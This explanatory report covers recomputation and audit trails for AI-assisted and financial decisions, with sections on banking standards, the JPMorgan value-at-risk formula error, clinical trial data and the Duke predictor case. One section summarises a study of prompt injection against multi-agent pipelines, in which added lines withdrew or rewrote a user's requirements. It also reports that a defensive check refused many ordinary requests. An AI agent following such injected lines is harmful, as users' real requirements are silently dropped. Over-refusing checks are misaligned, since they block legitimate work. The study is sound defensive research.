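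Proving a breach can require much less evidence than proving compliance. One unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved every email, if the list of approvals is complete. The correct income and the first three debts are enough to show that the lender's loan broke the cap. To confirm that another loan was within the cap, the auditor would need evidence that no debts were missing.

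### Failed and repeated steps

Suppose a purchasing agent places a $90 order, the connection fails, and the agent tries again. If the first order also went through, the agent has spent $180, but a log that omits the apparently failed attempt would show only $90. If the first order never reached the supplier, a total that counts both attempts would be $90 too high.

The log should keep every attempt, with its time, its outcome and an identifier that also appears in the supplier's records. An auditor can then count the orders the supplier confirms. If the agent reuses the identifier when it retries, the log also needs a separate number for each attempt, so that two charges do not look like one.

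Sometimes the outside record is missing as well. In another part of Zhao's example, an email has no identifier to link it to an approval, and the approval server has lost its log for that hour. Zhao does not count this as a breach, because the approval may have been in the lost log. The auditor should report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

### An audit trail in three layers

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a three-layer architecture that combines technical logs with records of human decisions. The architecture covers a language model from its training data to its everyday use.

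- **Capture:** Small pieces of code record events such as the start of a training run or the release of a new version. People record approvals, exceptions to the usual controls, and formal statements, for example that a dataset's licence permits its use. Each decision includes the person responsible and the reasons.
- **Store:** The software adds each event to a hash chain. Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Organisations can add signatures and outside timestamps.
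- **Use:** Auditors verify the chain, reconstruct a timeline, compare versions of the system and export evidence. The system can log these exports too.

In one invented example, a bank's AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With this trail, investigators could find out which version was running, which instructions it had and who had approved its release. An outside supplier of the model may not want to share its full log. It can instead publish a signed reference to a log entry, with a few details such as the model version and a hash, and the bank can link that reference to its own records.

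The architecture also supports a limited completeness check. An organisation can require an approval entry before every release, and software can then flag any release that lacks one. The check works only if somebody logged the release.

Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype that connects to common AI development tools. For requests to a running model, it stores hashes and, if the organisation wants them, short previews. An auditor with a stored copy of a request could check it against the hash to confirm that the model received the same text. But the auditor could not recover a the contents of a payslip from its hash, so a lender would have to store the source records as well.

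Replaying the prototype's chain would not detect a complete rebuild or the removal of the last entries, because the chain has no outside anchor. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying it confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the trail is therefore too strong for the prototype. Their optional outside timestamps would address this. They have not yet studied how auditors use the trail in practice.

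### What a valid signature establishes

AI agents in a pipeline also pass instructions to each other, and digital signatures can protect these messages. The sender's software creates a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's software uses it to check that the message has not changed. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signing messages keeps a user's requirements intact.

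In the experiment, one agent read a request and listed its mandatory requirements for the other agents. Each item contained an exact quotation from the request and a rule that ordinary code could check. Code signed the list, verified it on arrival, and compared the final decision with every rule. The 48 invented requests concerned IT access, financial approvals and new suppliers. Two of the three models received only 36 of them.

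In some runs, the researchers attacked the list by changing a requirement after the first agent had written it. In others, they added a line to the original request that withdrew or rewrote a requirement, or told the agent to leave it out. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's real requirements.

| Model | Unsigned list, changed in transit | Signed list, changed in transit | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, line added before signing |
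|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Signing stopped the changes in transit because the system refused to continue when a signature did not match. Like AuditWeave's perfect score, this follows from the construction. With Qwen3-8B, the system refused in 97.9% of these runs, so signing prevented bad decisions but left the work unfinished.

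Signing did not prevent the attacks on the original request. All 129 signed lists from those runs passed the signature check, and every decision that broke a requirement came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it. Some lists were wrong even without an attack. When the researchers gave the Qwen3-8B system correct lists, none of its decisions broke a requirement, which suggests that the remaining errors came from how the first agent read the request.

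In the same way, a signature on the lender's list of three debts would be valid even though the fourth is missing.

Chen and colleagues then tested a set of checks to run before signing. The most important one searched the original request for words such as "must" and "only", and refused to sign if the list did not cover the sentences containing them. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every harmful decision caused by the added lines. They also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 were refused with good reason because they would have led to a decision that broke a requirement. The researchers took some of the checks' search phrases from the attacks themselves, so an attacker who used different wording might get past the checks.

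## Recomputation in banking and financial audit

Banks and their auditors compared reported figures with the underlying records long before AI systems prepared decisions. They face the lender's problem on a much larger scale. A global bank's exposure to one borrower may include loans, guarantees and trades across many subsidiaries, and the bank must keep the total within a limit.

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not add up their risk exposures quickly or accurately. In response, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239) in 2013. Eleven of the fourteen principles concern banks, and three concern their supervisors. The principles cover risk models as well as totals, and the first group of global banks had until January 2016 to comply.

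### What BCBS 239 requires of banks

Four of the principles matter most for recomputation.

| Principle | What a bank should do | What this could mean for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Data architecture | Use single identifiers or common naming rules for customers and accounts across the group | Find both accounts of a customer who appears under two names |
| Accuracy of risk data | Reconcile the data with its sources, including accounting records where appropriate | Compare the debts in the calculation with the debt register |
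| Completeness | Capture all material exposures, including those outside the balance sheet | Include a guarantee that the applicant gave for someone else's loan |
| Accuracy of reports | Reconcile reports with the risk data and keep a list of validation rules | Compare the reported ratio with the stored income and debts |

A bank may keep several data models instead of a single database, as long as automated procedures reconcile them. The Committee defines reconciliation as comparing items or outcomes "and explaining the differences", so a bank that finds a €150 gap and adjusts the total without explaining the difference has not reconciled its figures.

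The Committee wants banks to automate most of this work and to reserve human intervention for steps that need professional judgement. Banks that rely on spreadsheets should control them effectively. They should also document each manual workaround, explain why it is appropriate and propose ways to reduce its effect on accuracy.

Banks' checks on risk reports connect each report to the risk data, and the risk data to its sources. They do not explicitly require anyone to recalculate the figures with separate code. Banks do need independent validation, but mainly to confirm that their processes work as intended, so it could miss a process designed to use one month's income where the rule requires twelve months'.

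A bank may leave out information only if the omission would not affect a decision. Omitting the fourth debt in the loan example seems to pass that test because the debt does not change the result, but the search limit that hid it could change the result for the next applicant. The Committee therefore also tells banks to consider the potential future effect of what they exclude.

### Lineage down to the column

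The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, expects lineage records, although BCBS 239 does not explicitly require them. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) calls for complete and current lineage for a bank's main risk indicators and the critical data behind them. The lineage should start where the bank first captures the data and follow each extraction, transformation and transfer.

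The guide sets the level of detail at the "data attribute", which the ECB says is often a column in a table. For the loan, such a record could show that the ratio uses the monthly payment column of the debt register and the pay column of the payroll table. This is more precise than naming the two tables, but it does not identify individual rows, so it would not reveal a missing debt.

Column-level lineage works well for tracing faults that affect every row. If a program converts all foreign debts at an outdated exchange rate, an auditor can use the lineage to find the conversion step. The six uses the ECB lists for lineage include tracing the source of a data error, checking whether controls are in the right places and supporting outside validation, but not reconstructing one customer's decision.

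When the ECB consulted on a draft of its guide, banks and other respondents asked for clarification on lineage detail, among other subjects. The ECB received 308 comments, according to its *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024). It replied that the guide complements rather than replaces BCBS 239, and that the recommendations are minimum expectations under existing law and add no new requirements.

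The guide also covers what happens after a bank finds a fault. The bank should keep a register of data problems, with the root cause of each and an estimate of how far serious errors affect its figures. Two people should check manual workarounds, and every change should leave an audit trail. If known data problems might lead the bank to underestimate a risk, it should add a safety margin to its estimate. A lender that knew its debt search was incomplete could similarly apply a lower cap until it had repaired the search.

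### Two of 31 banks

Ten years after BCBS 239 appeared, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reported how supervisors rated 31 global banks on each principle, using data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with all the principles, and no principle was fully met by all 31.

The other 29 banks may still have had usable data. Most banks were rated at least "largely compliant", a rating for those that needed only minor changes. The previous report, from 2020, had found no fully compliant banks. But progress after 2019 was uneven, and the average rating for the accuracy of risk reports fell. Part of that decline may reflect stricter inspections, which can uncover problems that were already there.

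The Committee attributes the delay to several causes:

- **Systems:** Many banks still had fragmented or outdated IT systems and depended on manual work. Some lacked common definitions and complete lineage, which made data faults harder to detect.
- **Management:** Boards often paid too little attention to data. Improvement programmes were underfunded or too narrow, and several banks underestimated how much their projects depended on one another.
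- **Changing scope:** Banks changed their businesses, needed more detailed data at shorter intervals, and extended their programmes to more subsidiaries and types of report.

Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year projects to repair widespread data problems. Most of them had read the principles more narrowly than their supervisors did. When a bank claims to be compliant, an auditor should therefore ask what the claim covers.

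There is some evidence that weak data leads to wrong figures. An ECB review that began in 2016 found that none of the 25 banks examined had fully followed BCBS 239. The ECB observed large-scale miscalculations of important risk ratios and limits, which it traced to reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, incomplete or inconsistent data, and weak controls. Many monthly risk reports took 40 working days or more to produce. The ECB's guide does not state how many of these errors changed a decision. It notes that banks rarely record losses from poor data systematically, so the benefit of better records is also hard to measure.

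### Letters, capital charges and fines

As the Basel Committee (2023) explained when it released the progress report, its decisions have no legal force, so enforcement depends on national and regional supervisors. In the 2022 assessment, supervisors mostly relied on follow-up letters and on independent reviews that banks had to arrange. They rarely required extra capital or restricted a bank's business, even where progress was poor. The Committee urged them to consider tougher measures.

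The ECB has since announced a stricter approach. Risk data was the worst-rated part of internal governance in its 2023 review of banks. In its guide, the ECB warns that banks that miss deadlines or report important risk indicators inaccurately may face sanctions and higher capital requirements. In severe cases, it can remove board members.

In July 2024, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Citigroup and its main bank about $136 million in total for making too little progress on problems that included data quality. The regulators were enforcing their own orders from 2020, not BCBS 239.

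### The formula behind JPMorgan's value at risk

JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss shows how one formula can distort a figure that controls are meant to protect. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the credit risk of companies or other borrowers. On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, according to an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. The loss later grew to about $6 billion.

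Value at risk is a model-based estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 95% level, losses should exceed $50 million on about one day in twenty. Banks set limits on value at risk.

A management task force investigated the loss, and the bank published its report in January 2013. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes one of the findings, that an error in a spreadsheet formula had lowered the office's value at risk. To measure how much a rate had changed, the formula subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided the difference by the sum of the two rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended.

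With r₁ as the old rate and r₂ as the new one, the two versions are:

Intended: (r₂ − r₁) ÷ ((r₁ + r₂) ÷ 2)

In the spreadsheet: (r₂ − r₁) ÷ (r₁ + r₂)

The rates in this table are invented.

| Old rate | New rate | Difference | Divided by the average | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 9.52% | 4.76% |
| 110 | 99 | −11 | −10.53% | −5.26% |
| 99 | 102 | 3 | 2.99% | 1.49% |

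The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change and therefore halved volatility, which measures the typical size of the changes. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, also describes the effect as halving the volatility input, which is not quite the same as halving the value at risk.

In a simple portfolio, halving the volatility also halves the value at risk. Suppose a position loses $10 million for every 1% rise in a rate, and the rate's daily volatility is 4%. If the daily changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the value at risk at the 95% level is 1.645 × 4 × $10 million, or $65.8 million.

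| | Volatility | Value at risk | Result under a $50 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 4% | 1.645 × 4 × $10 million = $65.8 million | Fail |
| Spreadsheet formula | 2% | 1.645 × 2 × $10 million = $32.9 million | Pass |

JPMorgan's portfolio was far more complex. Its office had recently switched to a new model, which gave a value at risk of $67 million for the first quarter of 2012. The bank later returned to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The first figure is 52% of the second, but the gap does not measure how much the spreadsheet error contributed, because the two models also differed in other ways.

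The $6 billion loss came from the trades themselves. The formula understated value at risk, which made the portfolio look safer and left more room under its limit. Treasury & Risk reports that the bank's task force assigned the spreadsheet only part of the blame.

### What would have exposed the error

An independent recomputation of the value at risk would have needed four things:

1. **The method in writing.** It had to state how to measure a change in a rate, so that a checker could compare the formula with the intention.
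2. **The positions held each day.** These had to come from the trading records, not from the model's own input sheet.
3. **Past market rates.** An outside supplier or another department could have provided them.
4. **Separate code.** Someone other than the model's developer had to write it.

JPMorgan's arrangements made it difficult to check the model by recomputation. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes a US Senate subcommittee's finding that the model's developer also operated it, at the portfolio manager's request. The model had untested components and relied on daily manual uploads of trading data. A checker who treated the uploaded data as source records could have repeated any mistake in the upload.

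The formula was easy to test. Anyone with the written method could have entered rates of 100 and 110 and seen that the spreadsheet returned 4.76% instead of the correct 9.52%. Rerunning the spreadsheet alone would not have revealed the error, because it would have returned 4.76% again.

Comparing the old model with the new one would have shown a large gap but not its cause. A bank introduces a new model to get a better estimate, so it expects some difference. To tell the intended changes from mistakes, a checker would have had to make each change on its own and record its effect, just as an auditor corrects the loan's income and debts one at a time.

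Another check, known as backtesting, compares the daily estimates with the gains and losses that follow, and requires no other data. If the 95% value at risk is correct, losses should exceed it on about 3 of 60 trading days. If the estimate is half the correct value and the gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses should exceed it on about 12. Backtesting takes weeks to give a clear answer, and it does not identify the faulty formula. It also depends on the bank valuing its positions honestly.

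None of these checks would have settled whether the new method was good. Forensic Legibility argues that the deeper problem was letting the office under the limit propose changes to the measurement. Recomputing with an approved method will confirm its results even if the method understates risk. A lender has the same problem if the team that runs its AI pipeline can also decide what counts as income.

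JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, reported improvements to the bank's governance of models. A board committee also recommended more systematic reports on model approvals and on breaches of important limits, and more regular internal audits of risk management. The Basel Committee had published BCBS 239 a week before the notice. Its principles on risk models and spreadsheets covered much of what had gone wrong, but banks still had three years to comply.

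### Recalculation and reperformance in financial audit

Financial auditors use more precise terms than bank supervisors do. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow AS 1105, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence. Three of its procedures closely resemble the checks on the loan.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Applied to the loan |
|---|---|---|
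| Recalculation | Checks the mathematical accuracy of documents or records | Divides €1,450 by €4,000 |
| Reperformance | Independently carries out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed | Repeats a loan officer's check of the income |
| Testing company information | Tests its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them | Compares the list of debts with the register |

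Recalculation only repeats the lender's arithmetic. Reperformance repeats the lender's procedure, so its value depends on how good that procedure was. If the loan officer's instructions were to check the income against only the latest payslip, an auditor who repeated the check would overlook the same eleven pay records.

The third procedure applies when a company gives its auditor a report or a list, for example of all loans above a certain size. The auditor also has to decide whether this information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. As with the lender's log and the bank statement, a completeness test has to start from the loan contracts, not the list.

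AS 1105 lets auditors test the company's controls over information instead of the information itself. This saves work when a reliable program produces the same report every month. For the loan pipeline, testing controls would be adequate only if one of them checked for missing debts. A control that compared each extracted debt with the register could work as designed and still miss that the search stopped at three debts.

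Under the standard, information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is also generally more reliable than information from inside it, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. A bank statement the auditor gets from the bank is therefore better evidence than the lender's copy.

### The 2024 changes on electronic data

The PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine large amounts of electronic data. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

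One amendment to AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gives to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company modified the information or the company's controls over those steps.

In the loan case, if a credit bureau sent the lender four debts and the lender's software kept only three, the lender's file would look like outside evidence but would no longer match what the bureau sent. The auditor could detect the change by asking the bureau for its own copy.

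Another amendment, to the standard on responding to audit risks, concerns items that an auditor's software selects for further investigation. Suppose a program recomputes 100,000 debt ratios and flags 400 mismatches. The auditor has to evaluate whether the mismatches are misstatements and whether they indicate a weak control or a risk missing from the audit plan. Correcting the 400 ratios would not be enough if the same search limit caused all the mismatches.

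Software makes it practical for financial auditors to test every item in a large set, but their aim is still to give reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement. One loan that exceeded its cap would rarely affect that conclusion, even though it matters a great deal to the borrower. A clean audit of a lender's accounts is therefore weak evidence that its individual loan decisions were correct.

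### Audit trails that can restore a record

Recomputation also requires the records as they stood when the pipeline made its decision. SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers, preserve their records. For many years, those that used electronic storage had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, they may keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead.

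The audit trail has to include every change and deletion, the date and time of each action and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. It must also let the firm re-create the original record. If an employee changes a €350 debt to €250, a hash chain can reveal the edit but cannot recover the old amount, which the audit trail still holds. A hash held by an outside party would complement the trail by showing whether an administrator had altered it.

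A lender would benefit most from a debt register that staff could restore to its state on the day of any past application. An auditor could then run a new query on that version. But the trail does not link the register to the debt ratio.

Rule 17a-4 covers the records that securities rules require firms to keep, not every draft. A similar rule for lenders would have to name intermediate results, such as the list of debts that the search returned, as well as the application and the final decision. Otherwise, lenders could discard those intermediate results.

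### Which practices carry over to AI-assisted decisions

Reconciliation with outside records is the easiest practice to apply to AI-assisted decisions, because it works the same way whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model produced the figure. The same is true of common customer identifiers, written definitions and restorable records. The ECB's register of data problems would also be useful to a lender, since a fault in one search tool can affect thousands of decisions.

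Other practices depend on features of accounting that AI pipelines usually lack. Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If a clerk enters only the debit or only the credit for a €900 payment, the books no longer balance. An AI pipeline that extracts a debt from a document creates no matching entry, so a missing debt causes no imbalance. Double entry also fails to reveal a transaction that nobody recorded.

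A lender can build a partial substitute by counting records at each step. If the register holds four debts for an applicant, the search should return four and the total should include all four. The lender has to get the register's count from a separate query, because a search tool that returned only three debts the first time would return three again.

Reperformance works best when the calculation is stable. An auditor can recompute interest on a loan years later and expect the same answer to the cent. Value at risk is harder to recompute because banks revise their models. A language model's classification of a payment as a loan instalment may also vary from run to run. Under BCBS 239, such estimates are a normal part of risk reporting, but banks should set standards for how reliable they must be. A lender could do the same for a language model by having people classify a sample of payments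 and measuring how often the model's classifications match theirs.

Financial audits also depend on legal arrangements. Audit firms for US-listed companies must register with the PCAOB, which inspects them and can penalise poor work. Bank supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties. A consultant hired by a lender to review its AI system can use the same procedures, but may lack the same access or independence. Outsiders therefore have less reason to rely on the consultant's conclusion, even if the calculations are correct.

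Supervisors can also ask a bank for specific risk data at short notice to test whether it can produce accurate figures in time. Any lender could copy this test by having its internal auditors choose twenty past loans at random and give staff two days to supply the source records and recompute each ratio. If staff can find the payslips but not the version of the debt register that the pipeline read, the lender knows which part of its record-keeping to repair.

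## Traceability from patient records to drug decisions

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on individual trial patients along with its results. The FDA's statisticians can therefore recalculate the drug's effect instead of relying on the company's figure.

### From a treatment effect to a hospital record

Suppose a trial reports that after twelve weeks, a drug lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 6 mmHg more than a placebo. In this invented example, we trace the result back to one patient's readings.

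| Record | What it contains | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported effect | Average change of −14 with the drug and −8 with the placebo | Anyone who reads the report |
| Analysis dataset | 158 at the start, 141 at week 12, a change of −17 | FDA statisticians |
| Tabulated trial data | Week 12 readings of 143, 140 and 140 | FDA statisticians |
| Case report form | 143, 140 and 140, as the trial nurse typed them | The company and the FDA |
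| Hospital record | 143, 140 and 149 | Company monitors and FDA inspectors who visit the hospital |

The nurse typed 140 on the case report form where the hospital record has 149. The correct average is 144, so the patient's blood pressure fell by 14, not 17. Every calculation made from the form is right, so a statistician who reran the analysis would not notice the mistake. The hospital record is the source record, and the case report form is a copy.

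If 200 patients took the drug, this error changes their average by only 0.015 mmHg. A trial's result can still be reliable despite scattered errors like this, as long as they don't favour one treatment. But a loan decision depends on one applicant's figures, so a single copying error can change the outcome.

### The files behind the analysis

The two middle layers follow standards from CDISC, an organisation that develops data formats for medicines research. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) arranges the collected data in standard tables, such as one for vital signs and one for side effects, with the same column names in every trial. Appsilon's *CDISC Standards for Open-Source Pharma Teams* describes the Analysis Data Model (ADaM) as the standard for "analysis-ready datasets". A statistician can run the planned analysis on these datasets without further preparation.

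In the example, the SDTM table has one row for each reading. The ADaM dataset can keep those three rows and add a fourth, marked as an average, with the value 141. ADaM also has optional columns that identify the SDTM table, column and row a value came from. Companies also copy some SDTM columns into ADaM unchanged to make values traceable, according to a set of answers from PHUSE, an association of specialists in clinical data. Together, these rows and columns give the record-level lineage that a basic OpenLineage record of the loan would lack.

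A separate file, Define-XML, describes the datasets. For the blood pressure column, it would explain that the value is the average of the three readings at a visit. The FDA and its Japanese counterpart require this file, according to O'Reilly's *Case Report Tabulation Data Definition (Define-XML)*. Certara's *The Dos and Don'ts of Define XML* (2025) quotes the FDA as calling it "arguably the most important part of the electronic dataset submission for regulatory review". Certara adds that companies interpret the CDISC standards differently and often add their own standards on top, so a reviewer new to a trial still needs clear descriptions.

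The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026), revised in June, sets out how companies should submit study data. The guide is not binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. It covers SDTM, ADaM and a third standard for animal studies. *FDA's Technical Conformance Guide for Study Data* explains that companies should also send a plan for standardising their data, for example early in a drug's development, so that the FDA can spot problems in time. The FDA also provides for a reviewer's guide, in which the company explains the datasets in prose. In recent editions, the FDA has also asked for the programs that created the analysis datasets and the main results.

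With these files, a statistician at the FDA can check the 6 mmHg in stages:

1. Read the statistical analysis plan, which the company should have completed before anyone analysing the data knew which patients received the drug.
2. Run the planned analysis on the ADaM dataset and compare the result with the reported effect.
3. Rebuild the ADaM dataset from the SDTM tables with new code, using the descriptions in Define-XML.

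The second step alone would repeat any mistake in the dataset. If the company's program had used the lowest of the three readings instead of their average, only the third step would reveal the error. An inspector has to compare the form with the hospital record to find the mistyped 140.

### ALCOA and the audit trail

Inspectors judge records like the nurse's by five criteria known as ALCOA, which R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* spells out as attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

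| Criterion | Blood pressure reading | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the nurse who took the reading | The log identifies the program or employee that entered the income |
| Legible | An inspector can still read it years later | An auditor can still open the stored payslip |
| Contemporaneous | The nurse wrote it down during the visit | The harness logged the search when it ran |
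| Original | The first recording or a certified copy | The payslip, not the model's summary of it |
| Accurate | The record has the value that the monitor displayed | The income matches what the employer paid |

The five ALCOA criteria do not include completeness, so the three debts in the loan file could meet all of them even though the fourth debt is missing. An extended version, ALCOA+, adds that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

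The FDA's regulation 21 CFR Part 11 requires electronic records to have secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. The trail must record when a user creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a change must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

If the nurse later corrected the 140 to 149, the trail would show both values and the time of the change. It would not reveal an uncorrected typing error, because the first entry was already wrong. A hash chain anchored outside the company would help protect the trail from tampering.

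### European rules on AI in medicines manufacturing

The EU has separate rules for factories that make medicines. Annex 11 of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems. European Pharmaceutical Review dates the annex's last substantive update to 2011, before manufacturers had much reason to think about machine learning. In July 2025, the European Commission and an international group of inspectors opened a consultation on a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI.

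Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. It had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that makers of veterinary medicines already have binding rules for computerised systems and data integrity, under an EU regulation that has applied since 16 July 2026.

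The draft Annex 22 applies to AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes language models from these critical uses. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, many companies objected to a categorical ban and preferred rules that depend on the risk of each use. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the EMA was reconsidering the exclusion ahead of a workshop planned for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

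Under the draft, a manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person takes responsibility for its outputs. The manufacturer then has to monitor that person's performance and keep records of the reviews, and in some cases the person may have to check every output.

Checking outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of production faults. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. The problem emerged only when someone compared several months of ratings and found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and, when it did not find them, rated some serious faults too low.

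The FDA also relies on human review. In an April 2026 warning letter, it told a manufacturer that an authorised person from the firm's quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the FDA has not made clear how much review is enough. A reviewer could read a report and find it plausible without recalculating anything in it.

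### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They selected the samples of laboratory-grown cancer cells that were most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, then built a model from the genes whose activity differed between the two groups. The model used the gene activity in a patient's tumour to estimate the probability that the tumour would respond to the drug.

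Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method, so two statisticians there, Baggerly and Coombes, tried to reproduce it. They had much of the raw data, but the published description did not explain all the steps. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they call their work "forensic bioinformatics", which means inferring what an analyst did from the data and the published results.

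| What the documentation left out or got wrong | How the statisticians worked it out |
|---|---|
| Names of the genes and cell samples in a data file | Transformed public data in different ways until the numbers matched |
| Which cell samples the cisplatin model used | Made a first guess, then changed one sample at a time until the software reproduced the published chart |
| How the model combined predictions for several drugs | Read formulas in spreadsheets and looked for patterns in the results |
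| Which group was sensitive and which resistant | Compared the groups with public measurements of drug sensitivity |

The first row concerns doxorubicin, for which the Duke team had posted a file with 8,958 rows and 144 columns but no gene or sample names. The statisticians discovered that someone had taken logarithms, rescaled each row, reversed the logarithms and rounded to two decimals. After doing the same to the public data, they could match every row. They found that the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped for the cell samples in the file.

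Only 84 of the 122 patient samples in the same file's test data were distinct, and some appeared as sensitive in one column and resistant in another. The team replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, but 15 of these were duplicates, and six of the duplicates had contradictory labels.

### A list that was one row out

For cisplatin, the published list of 45 genes did not separate sensitive from resistant cells. Baggerly and Coombes had seen gene lists from the same group that were off by one row, so they tried the next row down for each gene. Where the list named the gene in row 97, for instance, they used row 98. The sensitive and resistant cells then separated clearly.

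They still had to find out which of 30 cell samples the model used. Their first guess reproduced 30 of the shifted genes. They tested all 60 ways of changing the status of one sample, kept the best change and repeated. This raised the match to 36 genes and then 41. With that selection, the Duke software produced a chart identical to the published one.

The Duke paper had singled out the four genes that never matched as biological support for its result. Two of the four could not have come from the data, because the type of chip used in the experiment did not measure them.

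Recomputing the predictions for combinations of drugs was harder. For one combination of four drugs, the team had added the four probabilities and subtracted their product. If each drug has a probability of 0.5, this gives 2 − 0.0625, or about 1.94, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The team then rescaled the results so that the highest became 1 and the lowest 0, which made each patient's score depend on the other patients in the group. Two other combinations each used a different rule, and none of the three rules was standard.

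The reported predictions for cyclophosphamide, one drug in these combinations, scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The statisticians' closest reconstruction scored 0.348. There was also reason to doubt that the method could work for cyclophosphamide, because the drug becomes active only after the body processes it and so has no direct effect on cells in a dish.

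The Duke researchers replied that nearly all the errors in their posted files were clerical and did not affect the tests. That could be true of a gene list shifted by one row. Reversed labels are more serious, because a model trained on them would recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors they had found, its predictions were no better than chance.

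### The trials and the official inquiry

By then, doctors at Duke were using the predictors to choose drugs for patients in three clinical trials, one for breast cancer and two for lung cancer. The trials had enrolled 127 of a planned 467 patients by July 2010, according to figures in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the report of the official inquiry. Duke's ethics board had considered the risk low because doctors were using the predictors only to choose between standard treatments.

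The statisticians had written to the Duke team from November 2006 to June 2007. *Nature Medicine* printed one of their letters with a rebuttal, and other letters were rejected. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the 2009 paper appeared and the National Cancer Institute (NCI), a US government agency, raised its own concerns.

Duke then asked two outside statisticians to review the predictors. They judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results. They also wrongly believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed predictor. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report on new errors, but the university withheld it from the reviewers at Nevins's request. The trials resumed early in 2010. The Institute of Medicine estimates that a thorough review would probably have taken four to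 six weeks of intensive work.

The NCI then obtained the data and code for the cisplatin test and could not reproduce the published results. Like the outside reviewers, it was working with data the Duke researchers had supplied, so in June 2010 it asked for the original records. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found the original measurements of how cancer cells had reacted to the drug, and they differed from the ones the NCI had received. The test's predictions were significantly associated with the supplied measurements, but the association disappeared completely with the original ones.

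Checking totals would not have been enough for another dataset, which covered 133 breast cancer patients. Of these, 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. The Duke version had the same totals, but it listed 12 responders as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders. Only a patient-by-patient comparison revealed the errors. The test appeared to work with the wrong outcomes but not with the correct ones.

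Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011. The journals retracted the papers behind the tests. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had altered datasets, including those 24 outcomes and the cisplatin data supplied to the NCI. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015). In 2009, Baggerly and Coombes had described simple errors. They could tell from their reconstruction that labels were wrong, but not whether anyone had changed them on purpose.

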